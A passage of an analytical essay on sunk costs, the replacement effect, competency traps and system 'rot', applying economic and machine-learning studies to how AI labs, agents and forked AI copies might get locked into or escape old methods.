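A design that gathers evidence before the system gives anything up worked better. In a warm-up stage, each round includes one test that removes a part of the harness and another that roughly doubles or halves how much the harness uses a part. The system runs these tests regardless of earlier results, and it labels a part with too little evidence as under-explored instead of discarding it. It then tries improvements to each part separately, at least three times, before concentrating on the most promising.

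On the main set of videos, the new design raised the score on hidden questions from 66.5% to 70.1%. The relative improvement averaged 6.2% across four sets of tasks, but on one set the gain was only 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. Lin and colleagues also stopped Claude from seeing the questions used for scoring, which reduced a different problem, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the warm-up.

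## Does past investment bind an AI that feels no attachment to it?

A laboratory whose customers would accept a new method may still stay with the old one because it has spent so much on it. Economists call a cost sunk when nobody can recover the money, and they usually advise ignoring it. But a large past investment can discourage a new method in three ways, and only one of them is a mistake:

- the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with a project because of the money already spent on it, when its prospects no longer justify spending more
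- the advantage of what a firm already owns, since the old method costs only what it takes to keep running, while the new one has to justify its full cost
- the replacement effect, in which an incumbent gains less than a newcomer from a new product because it displaces the incumbent's own profits

An AI would avoid the sunk cost fallacy if it compared only future costs with future benefits, but the same comparison would lead it to the other two.

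### Throwing good money after bad

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students act as executives in a simulated company. Some gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, learned how that division did over the next five simulated years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others inherited the first decision from someone else. Players were most likely to put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, which suggests that they were defending their own judgment. The result may not be robust, since the entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's online record of replications lists two later attempts to repeat the study, one with mixed results and one that failed.

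*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran the design 2,000 times on OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | Division had done badly | Division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

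The model moved most of the money away from a failing division, and slightly more when it had made the earlier choice itself. Staw found the opposite in people, who gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves.

The same model behaved very differently when its prompt described it as a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and he or she also faced a divorce and a child's college fees. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This result fits career concerns at least as well as the fallacy, because an executive whose own wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it. Barkett and colleagues also report that pairs of models deliberating as equals backed the failing division 99.2% of the time. That figure is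 hard to trust, because the average allocations reported for the two halves of the experiment do not match the average reported for the whole.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In each of twelve versions of the test, mentioning an earlier investment changed how often the model continued a project by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Telling the model that it was in a sunk-cost experiment made no difference. In a conformity test, by contrast, the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when told what the test was, and never otherwise. However, the sunk-cost test was easy because the text stated that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective.

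Some models do show the sunk cost fallacy. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024) quotes Llama 3.1 choosing to stay at a losing casino table because "I have already invested $500 in chips". In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models played a game about filling fishing nets, which psychologists designed to measure how long people persist with a goal they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models ranged from one extreme of persistence to the other. Because models vary so much, the fallacy seems to depend on how developers train them, and a developer could test a model for it before relying on its advice.

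### Agents that follow an old trail

An agent can persist with a poor approach without valuing what it has spent. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about invented people and organizations and a small collection of documents to search. They began some runs by inserting a record of ten searches along a trail that led nowhere, and comparison runs by inserting an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The agent then had twelve searches or document readings of its own, and they measured whether it ever switched to a productive line of search.

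Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in more than 80% of trials. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the dead end. The inserted work had used up none of the agent's twelve actions. The prompt asked the agent to continue from where it had left off, which may explain part of the effect.

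Xiao and Yu also described identical work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in switching. If the agents had been defending their own judgment, as Staw's students seemed to, they should have switched more readily when the work was described as someone else's. The mere presence of the record seems to have influenced them. A firm that gave every new agent its full notes on method A could therefore pass on a preference for A to agents that had never used it.

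### What a laboratory already owns

Suppose a laboratory has paid 100 for chips that suit its current design and will last two more years. Running the current design on them for those two years costs 40 in electricity. A new design would do the same work for 20 in electricity but needs different chips that cost 70.

| | Current design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that owns the current chips | 40 | 90 |
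| Newcomer with no chips | 140 | 90 |

The laboratory is right to keep its design, and the newcomer is right to choose the new one. The laboratory would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if the new design's total cost fell to 30 and the laboratory still refused to switch because it had paid 100 for its chips.

The answer also depends on what the old chips would sell for. If someone would buy them for 60, keeping them means giving up that 60, so the current design costs 100 and the laboratory should switch. Chips that can run many designs have many possible buyers, but a chip built to run one design very fast may have none once that design goes out of use. Its owner therefore has more reason to keep the current design.

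Practice works like the chips, because it raises what a learner gives up by switching. In the two-method example, a learner skilled at A earns 6 from it and would give up 3 on its first use of B. A beginner would earn only 5 from A and give up 2.

Some investments in AI development constrain a laboratory more than others. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, and the resulting weights usually can't be moved into a model with a different design, though a new model can learn from an old one's answers. But newer models soon outperform old ones, so old weights probably don't constrain a laboratory for long.

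Data is easier to reuse. Text collected for one model can train almost any other, although people's ratings of one model's answers may be less useful for a model that answers differently. The software that prepares data and divides training across thousands of chips is often tuned to a particular design. Rewriting it should become cheaper as AI does more of the programming, unless the code has become too tangled to change easily.

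Chips are probably the hardest investment to escape, because they also affect how good a new design appears to be. Suppose design B needs half as many calculations as design A for the same result, but existing chips perform B's calculations at a quarter of the speed. B then takes twice as long as A on those chips, so a laboratory that tests both will conclude that A is better. On chips made to run B's calculations at full speed, B would take half as long as A. But a chip maker has little reason to produce such chips until laboratories use B, which they won't do while it looks slow.

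This competency trap comes from hardware rather than practice, and it could affect every laboratory that buys the same chips. No rival would then be free to overtake the others by using B.

A laboratory that owns its chips may never get to choose them from scratch, even though they wear out every few years. If a third need replacing each year, the new ones have to work with software and equipment chosen for the other two-thirds, so the laboratory has a reason to buy the same kind again.

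### Profits that a new product would displace

The replacement effect comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). Suppose an incumbent's old product will earn 60 in the coming years. A new product would earn 100, cost 50 to develop and take all of the old product's customers. A newcomer would gain 100 − 50 = 50 by developing it. The incumbent would also lose the 60 from its old product, so it would end up 10 worse off (100 − 50 − 60 = −10). It would develop the product only if the cost were below 40, whereas a newcomer would do so at any cost below 100.

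This calculation includes no sunk costs. The 60 is future profit, and it would count just as much if the old product had cost nothing to develop. A firm that had spent heavily on a product nobody buys any more would have no profits to protect. The calculation is correct, so an AI with no attachment to the old product would get the same answer as a human manager.

An AI company's existing subscriptions could reduce what it gains from a better model. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month for its current model, and a better one would keep all of them and attract another 100,000. The company would gain $2 million a month, while a newcomer that won the same 1.1 million customers with that model would gain $22 million. The incumbent would gain more than $2 million if some of its customers would otherwise leave.

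### When a rival might get there first

The result can reverse if customers might leave. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's monopolist had no reason to fear that someone else would innovate first. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist who faced that threat.

Suppose that if the incumbent doesn't develop the new product, a newcomer will. The incumbent would then cut the price of its old product to keep some customers, and would earn 10 while the newcomer earned 70. The incumbent's choice is now between earning 100 and earning 10, because it will lose the 60 it earns today either way. A patent on the new product is therefore worth 90 to the incumbent and only 70 to the newcomer, so the incumbent will outspend the newcomer to get it. If development costs 50, the incumbent gains 40 by developing the product, whereas without the threat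 of a newcomer it would lose 10. The patent is worth more to the incumbent because a single owner of both products earns 100, compared with a total of 80 for two competing owners.

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* notes that Gilbert and Newbery treated invention as certain. In their model, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead lets the incumbent keep its rival out. Real research is less predictable. If the newcomer might take ten years or fail altogether, an incumbent that hurries gives up its 60 sooner than it had to. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on nobody being able to sell a patent. If firms can sell patents, he argued, newcomers that are better at research will always win the race.

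### Measuring the effect in disk drives

Theory therefore gives an incumbent reasons both to delay and to hurry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these forces in the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disk drives between 1981 and 1998, during which Seagate cancelled its small drive to suit its existing customers. The paper attributes at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers to the replacement effect.

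An earlier draft, Igami (2013), describes the method. He first estimated how readily buyers would switch between the two drive sizes, and used this to work out what a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. He then looked for the development costs that best explained when each firm adopted the new drive, entered the market or left it. Finally, he reran the model with one influence removed at a time. The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

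| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All influences present | 10.3 |
| No replacement effect | 5.3 |
| No attempt to get ahead of rivals | 16.5 |
| Same development costs for incumbents and newcomers | 51.7 |

To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. This cut the gap by about half in the draft and by somewhat more in the published estimate. The third row supports Gilbert and Newbery, since incumbents would have been even slower without the threat from rivals, but that threat was too weak to close the gap.

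The last row suggests that past investment also helped incumbents. Their estimated cost of adopting the new drive was less than half the newcomers', perhaps because they already knew how to make and sell drives. The comparison is uncertain because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami could not calculate margins of error for either figure. He also assumed that every firm correctly foresaw future demand and costs. Seagate did not, so some of the delay that the model attributes to protecting profits may have come from poor forecasts.

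### A research system and an AI-run firm

An AI research system that its laboratory keeps for its own use has no revenue, so it has no old profits to protect and the replacement effect does not apply. Suppose its current design produces work worth 60 and a new one would produce work worth 100 at a cost of 50. The system would also decline to switch, but only because it would spend 50 to gain 40. If the new design produced the extra 40 every year, the system would recover the cost in fifteen months and should switch.

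The chips, software and skills that a research system already has would still be reasons to keep its current design. Its notes might be too, if it reads them the way Xiao and Yu's agents read their inserted records. The system could fall into a competency trap if a new design would improve with use, because a comparison based on first results would include everything needed to switch but only part of the benefit.

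An AI-run firm would face all of this, and it would also have existing profits to lose. The replacement effect could even be stronger if its staff had no personal ambitions. In a human firm, people in a new division can build careers on a new product, so they may push it through even when it would lower the firm's total profit. Copies of one AI that cared only about that total would abandon the product because of the loss of 10.

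A firm would have less reason to protect its old profits by holding back a better model while rivals could launch a similar product, since those profits would be at risk anyway. A firm far ahead of all its rivals, as in the classic story of an intelligence explosion, would be closer to Arrow's secure monopolist. It would have less reason to sell a better model to its existing customers, but its old profits would give it no reason to hold back a model that it used only for its own research.

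## Do systems grow harder to change as they adapt?

A learner can know that a new method is better and still be held back by what it has built for the old one. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this happens to most complex systems. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he hypothesizes that a system that adapts to one context tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. He calls this rot, as programmers do when it happens to a program after years of changes.

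In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists firms, empires and legal systems among the things that rot. He also includes human brains, which rely more on stored knowledge and less on quick reasoning as they age, and machine-learning systems, which usually learn a domain less easily after training on a very different one. He counts the innovator's dilemma as rot in product design.

Worn materials are easier to deal with, because an owner can keep a car or a building close to its original condition by replacing parts. A system that has changed its own structure to suit its circumstances seldom has replaceable parts. Programmers try to slow software rot by refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and some say they have stopped it completely. Hanson thinks these successes occur mostly in small, simple systems with stable surroundings, or where people put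 in enormous effort.

Rot would make a competency trap worse. In the two-method example, B would cost more to adopt with every year spent on A.

### Architecture and content

Hanson divides a system into content, which people can easily add or change without touching the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. He accepts that the division is a matter of degree. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change.

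Suppose every feature of a program reads the same file format. Adding a feature takes two days, and moving to a better format takes half a day for each existing feature. The move takes 5 days when the program has 10 features and 200 days when it has 400. If the move would save 50 days of work, it is worth making at 10 features but not at 400. Adding the next feature still takes two days, so a team that only adds features would see no sign of a problem.

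The computer scientist Daniel Lemire rejected the hypothesis in 2015, and Hanson quotes his objections at length. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for personal computers with Intel's 386 chip. Linux now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android phones, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers have changed the Apache web server so often that its name is a pun on "a patched server". Lemire also argued that new programming languages are usually less flexible at first than old ones. He thought young programmers like to start from scratch partly because writing code is more fun than reading it. But he accepted that software becomes hard to change when people adapt it quickly without proper testing, documentation or design.

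Hanson answered that these systems lasted because nobody had to change their core architecture. A design that suits a stable problem can grow for decades, but a very different approach or environment eventually forces people to start again. He thought people start again far too often for youthful arrogance to be the only reason.

This answer gives up some of the original hypothesis, because Linux was written for the 386 and then adapted to new contexts, including phones and internet servers. The narrower claim, that a core gets harder to replace as people build on it, is plausible but hard to test, because Hanson could define a successful system's architecture as whatever part of it stayed the same. It also leaves open how often progress needs a new core.

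Some of Hanson's other cases have different explanations. Seagate, for instance, could make the smaller drive, but its customers didn't want it. A commenter on Hanson's blog similarly thought that rot wasn't needed to explain why older scientists resist new theories. In the commenter's view, it was enough that their reasoning slows with age and that most of their knowledge belongs to the old theory, which gives them a reason to defend it.

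### Species, and a mind that lasts forever

Hanson makes one clear exception for species that can live in many environments. If adapting made every species less adaptable, life as a whole would have become worse at coping with change over the Earth's history. The only survivors would be recent descendants of species that had stayed unchanged in a few stable places. Instead, generalist species seem to stay adaptable, although all their members age and die.

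Hanson thinks preventing rot probably takes a lot of resources, because if evolution had found an easy way to do it, he sees no clear reason why organisms would still age. Some species may have gone without prevention and done well for a while before dying out, leaving the species that used resources on it.

Some people expect a simple, general learning algorithm to produce a superintelligence that improves itself indefinitely and keeps its values forever. Hanson suspects that they "have not sufficiently considered system rot". He doesn't show that such a mind would rot, but his criticism is fair because a system that keeps rewriting itself adapts more than anything on his list.

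Hanson still held this view in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025). He pointed out that half the companies in the S&P 500 were not in it twenty years ago. He said that society stays healthy because it keeps replacing old firms, and that software may need to be replaced in the same way. If so, rot, like a competency trap, would mainly count against the idea that one system could keep improving forever.

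### Networks that stop learning

Researchers can test directly whether artificial neural networks grow harder to change by giving a network one task after another and measuring how well it learns each. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) did this with pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. Each task was to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to a new pair, keeping nearly all its weights. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

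Networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model, or worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would have scored 50%.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time. Up to about 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, so its earlier learning helped. By 100 kinds, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. The early benefit, which isn't part of Hanson's hypothesis, would make the later loss easy to overlook.

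Dohare and colleagues found that many of the units (the network's simple processing elements) had become inactive or duplicated one another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts a tiny share of the least-used units with random weights during training. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This kept the networks learning throughout the experiments. A penalty on large weights also worked well on the picture pairs, and scores were still rising after 5,000 tasks.

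A restarted unit contributes nothing at first, so a rule that always replaced the least useful unit would immediately replace it again. The algorithm protects each new unit for a fixed number of updates (100 in the experiment with pairs of pictures). Method B needed the same kind of protection during its early rounds.

Dohare and colleagues compare their method to variation and selection in evolution. The comparison also fits Hanson's exception, since the network stays adaptable while its units are replaced, as a species does while its members die. But the remedy took few resources in these networks, whereas Hanson guessed that preventing rot takes many.

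### Resetting part of a network

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in agents that learn by trial and error. Because these agents train repeatedly on stored experience, they can fit their first experiences too closely and then learn little from later ones. In one test, the researchers updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 pieces of experience alone. The robot had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

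Another robot agent performed poorly when it updated its network nine times per step instead of the usual once. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings and a fresh network, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible score. The failing agent had collected enough experience to do well, but its network could no longer learn from it.

They therefore periodically reset the last layers of an agent's network, or the whole network if it was small, and kept the stored experience. The average over the middle half of scores rose by 26% on 26 Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two other learning methods on simulated movement tasks. After a reset, the movement agents usually regained their earlier level within a few thousand steps. Resets brought no major benefit on tasks that had shown no problem to begin with. Periodically emptying the stored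 experience did serious harm.

A later study, *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, showed that such agents can keep learning without a reset, and traced much of the trouble to overestimates of future reward. If a better learning method prevents these overestimates, the agent doesn't have to be reset and relearn what it knew.

### Do large language models lose the ability to learn?

Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than a modern language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

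The models trained on eight languages in repeated cycles, and all of them eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse from the second cycle on, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline, so the other languages helped with Vietnamese for a long time. Smaller models in the study also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so sudden changes of language cannot be the only cause. Large weights, inactive units and faulty attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) all appeared in some declining models, but none tracked the decline in every case.

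Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks, and P is the number of weights, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

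These figures are consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, that study found one-billion-weight models responded less well to further training after training on more than about 2 trillion tokens, but it found no consistent decline in seven-billion-weight models trained on 2 trillion. It also argued that the decline is especially severe when the later training differs from the earlier training, which is close to what Hanson's hypothesis would predict.

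For a model with a trillion weights, the formula predicts a decline at about 540 trillion tokens, roughly 86 times the size of the 167-language collection the researchers drew their text from. The estimate is very uncertain because that model would be more than 3,000 times larger than any they tested. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer who trains each large model once and then starts over may never encounter the problem. An AI that learned from its own work for years could encounter it, especially if it learned by trial and error. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot ant learned to walk, but its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps and it was failing every attempt after 20 million, although its surroundings had not changed.

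### Code that agents maintain

The code an agent works on can deteriorate even if the agent's weights never change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages. In one, agents had to write a program that searches Python files, then add support for other languages, and later add searches based on the structure of the code. An agent that had written its first version only for Python would have to undo much of it. At each stage, the agent received the new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

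No model got through every stage of any problem, and the best passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects written mainly by people. It also rose about five times faster per stage in the agents' code than per change in the typical human project. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one stage can add a whole feature, while a single change to an established project may alter a few lines.

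When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, the code started out better but generally went on deteriorating at about the same rate. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish. The prompt also reduced the share of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Messier code is not necessarily harder to change. The share of stages that passed the basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but the later requirements may have been more difficult. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, controlled for difficulty by having each agent do the same task twice, once starting from code that human developers had changed and once from code that the agent had changed itself. They tested five coding systems and two models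 on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects.

| Starting code in the agent's own version | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success here means completing the new task with all the earlier tests still passing. When only the new task is counted, agents did 5.6 percentage points worse when working from their own code.

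When the agent's earlier code worked, building on it was no harder than building on the developers' code. The damage came from unrepaired mistakes. Two-thirds of the agents' versions already failed an earlier test, and the agents, which had not been told about the faults, almost never fixed them. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the failure had little to do with the code deteriorating.

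This is evidence against rot in short sequences, and it suggests running all the old tests before accepting a change as an easy precaution. It is weaker evidence about the large systems Hanson has in mind, because the typical project had about 1,700 lines of code, the typical change affected 17 of them, and no sequence went beyond three changes. Orlanski and colleagues cite a benchmark that links agents' work across 98 milestones, on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, but without a comparison like Pan's, nobody can tell how much of that fall was due to rot.

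If AI agents replaced every programmer at a firm, they would inherit its code, including any rot in it. The rot is therefore structural, though agents might be better than people at repairing it.

### What a fresh start removes

An AI system can deteriorate in its weights, its accumulated memory or the code around it, and resetting one of these does not reset the others.

| Where the rot is | How to start afresh | What is lost |
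|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train a new network, reset part of the old one, or load an earlier saved copy | Computing power for a new network, or whatever the system learned after the saved copy |
| Memory | Delete the agent's notes | Useful lessons along with the misleading ones |
| Surrounding code | Rewrite it | Years of small fixes, and the work of rebuilding every feature |

Weights are the easiest part to restore exactly, since a developer can keep a copy of every version. Training again from scratch costs more, and Dohare and colleagues note that it may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Nikishin's results suggest that if a system keeps its data, much of its network can be discarded with very little loss.

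The same approach might work for memory, if an agent kept the raw records of what it had tried and deleted the conclusions it had drawn from them. Claude would delete its note that the frame count was "MINED OUT" but keep the score behind it, so that a later version could judge the score again. The records could still make an agent less likely to change course, as they did with Xiao and Yu's agents.

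Rewriting code is the hardest, and starting a new session doesn't help, because agents in both coding studies began every task in a new session and still inherited the old faults. According to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, written by the podcast's host, Hanson doubts that complete rewrites usually work, because the old system keeps changing while the new one is catching up. He accepts that a team can replace an old system piece by piece, but thinks this only delays the system's end.

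Suppose a program has 400 features and gains 100 a year, while a second team rebuilds it at 150 features a year. The new version would take eight years to catch up. If AI agents could rebuild 1,000 features a year while the old program still gained 100, it would take about five months. But if the firm also used agents to add 950 features a year to the old program, the rewrite would take eight years again. Faster programming therefore shortens a rewrite only if the owner limits how much of it goes into expanding the old program.

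Hanson's forecast for emulated minds, or ems, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains, involves a more complete fresh start. He guessed that an em would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and have to be replaced with a copy of a fresh scan of a young person. The replacement would be as flexible as the old em once was, but it would have none of its experience, because a brain keeps skills and memories in the same connections. An AI agent that stores its notes in files, by contrast, can keep them when its model is replaced.

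## How far would copying, resetting and parallel variants let an AI escape?

Forking, resetting and running parallel variants would let the owner of a software system do roughly what Seagate's owners could not do with their firm: save a copy of it as it was in 1985, order the copy to build small drives, run both for three years and keep the better one. How much this would help depends on how much the copies differ and how the owner chooses between them.

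### Why firms barely evolve

Incompetent firms go bankrupt, so it seems natural to expect firms to improve over the generations as species do. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that this happens very little, because selection builds on itself only if the survivors' successors resemble them. He started from the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

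change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is the number of successors something leaves divided by the average number. Suppose half the firms in a group use method A and leave 0.9 successors each on average, while the other half use method B and leave 1.1. The covariance between using method B and relative fitness is 0.05, so the share of firms using B rises from 50% to 55% in one generation, but only if successors use the same method as their parents.

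Firms often don't meet that condition. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of a firm's character comes from its key officers, and a chief executive can't be duplicated when the firm spins off a division. If each generation of spin-offs kept half of its parents' advantage over the average firm, only 6% of the original advantage would remain after four generations. Continued selection wouldn't help much. If it added 1 unit of advantage each generation and copying then lost half of the total, a line of firms would never be more than 1 unit ahead after copying. If copying kept 90%, the limit would be 9 units, and perfect copying would impose no limit.

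Cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that firms have had ten generations at most.

Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Some firms remain much more efficient than others, yet the efficient ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. He argues that this is because firms have variation and selection but can't replicate. A large firm's new division may have none of the firm's strengths.

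A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that firms can copy a rival's successful idea without reproducing. That must be true of some ideas, but another commenter replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines AI-run firms copying whole teams as well as individuals, so that a small group that had worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once. An owner could start a hundred copies of an AI as good at building hardware companies as Elon Musk, and give each one $100 million and a different industry. Patel wonders whether a firm might also give more money and computing power to the departments that performed best.

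A drawback of faithful copying is that identical copies would hardly evolve. Yudkowsky made this point about nanodevices, hypothetical microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. If every copy were exact, no copy would have a trait that helped it reproduce faster than the others, so the covariance between traits and reproduction would be close to zero. A hundred copies of one AI would be in the same position until something made them differ.

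Yudkowsky was writing about complex adaptations, which need selection over many generations. Escaping a competency trap takes much less, though. A commenter on his post noted that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if the variant that matters already exists. The two-method learner would need only one fork that practised B for long enough.

### What a fork can do that an employee cannot

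Copying changes how much a learner must give up to find out whether a method is worth learning. The harder version of method B yields 3 for each of the first twenty uses and then, if it improves, 10. Compared with staying on A, which yields 6 a round, a learner with forty rounds left would lose 60 over the first twenty rounds of B and could gain 80 over the last twenty. Trying B is worthwhile only if its chance of improving is above 75%.

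If the owner has a thousand copies of this learner, one can practise B for twenty rounds while the rest carry on with A. If B improves, the owner copies that skill to the rest. The trial still loses 60, but success gains 80,000, so it is worth running if B has more than a 0.075% chance of improving, or about one in 1,300.

A firm with a thousand employees could also have one of them test B and would learn just as much about whether B improves. But the other employees would then have to practise B themselves. With twenty rounds left, they would spend all twenty practising at 3 a round and gain nothing. If good teaching halved the practice they needed, each would gain 10, and the firm about 10,000. The software owner gains eight times as much from the same discovery, so it makes sense for that owner to test far less promising methods.

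This calculation assumes that the fork's skill can move to the other copies intact. The transfer is easy if the skill consists of notes and code, or if the copies are otherwise identical. If each copy had spent those twenty rounds learning a different job, replacing them all with the fork would erase what they had learned.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Forking can also reduce the hot stove effect. In the earlier example, a learner that tries a better but unpredictable option once drops it 31% of the time. Suppose an owner makes five forks that each try the option once, and keeps the option if any fork gets a good result. If the trials are independent, the owner drops the option only 0.3% of the time.

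The trials may not be independent, because the forks might judge the option by the same test questions, read the same misleading note or start from the same wrong belief. The last column below is based on an assumed 50% chance that all the forks see the same evidence, in which case using more than one fork doesn't help.

| Forks | Chance that all drop the better option, independent trials | Chance with an even chance of shared evidence |
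|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 15% |

Adding more copies can't push the last column below 15%, which is half of 31%. Making the copies less alike helps much more. If the chance of shared evidence were 10%, all five forks would drop the option only 3% of the time.

Keeping an option whenever any fork gets a good first result also means keeping more bad options. The worse option in that example has a 31% chance of a lucky first result, so at least one of five independent forks will get one 84% of the time. The owner then has to run more tests to find out which results were luck. If the owner averages the five results instead, the chance of dropping the good option is 13%, and so is the chance of accepting the bad one. A single learner would do equally well if it committed to five trials in advance. Forking gets the trials done sooner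 and prevents one early failure from stopping the rest, but it doesn't reduce the resources they use.

Runs of the same model can differ by luck, as in Lin and colleagues' video system, where only half of the runs started using more frames. An owner treating the runs as parallel variants could have copied the successful code into the others. But Claude wrote the code in every run, so any good idea it tended to dismiss without trying would probably be missing from all of them.

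### How much variety a group needs

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) examined this question with a simulation. The simulated world has 30 features, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every feature, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion, and their beliefs are random at the start. The organization also has a code, its shared body of accepted truth, which starts at 0 on every feature.

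People and the code then learn from each other. In each period, a person whose belief differs from the code's adopts the code's belief with a probability that measures how quickly people conform. The code moves toward the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Nobody observes the world directly, so the organization can improve only by drawing on differences between its members' beliefs.

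If the world and the staff stay the same, everyone eventually holds the same beliefs and learning stops. March ran his simulation 80 times for each setting and found that the organization ended up knowing most when its code, the beliefs it teaches its members, adapted quickly to people who conformed slowly. People who conform quickly adopt the code's errors too, which leaves no differing beliefs to improve it.

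A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the benefit from variety but the fast learners received most of it, so nobody had an obvious reason to learn slowly. An owner of AI agents can set each agent's learning speed, and an agent with no stake of its own needs no incentive to learn slowly.

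Identical copies would do badly in this model. Suppose fifty agents start with the same beliefs about the 30 features, with 10 right, 10 wrong and 10 blank. The code can only adopt beliefs that somebody holds, so it can never be right about more than 10 features. March's fifty people each knew equally little at the start, but their beliefs differed, and in the cases he plotted for a stable organization, they ended up right about at least 70% of the features.

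March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. Turnover made the code worse when people conformed slowly, but a moderate amount improved it when they conformed quickly. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was not yet in the code.

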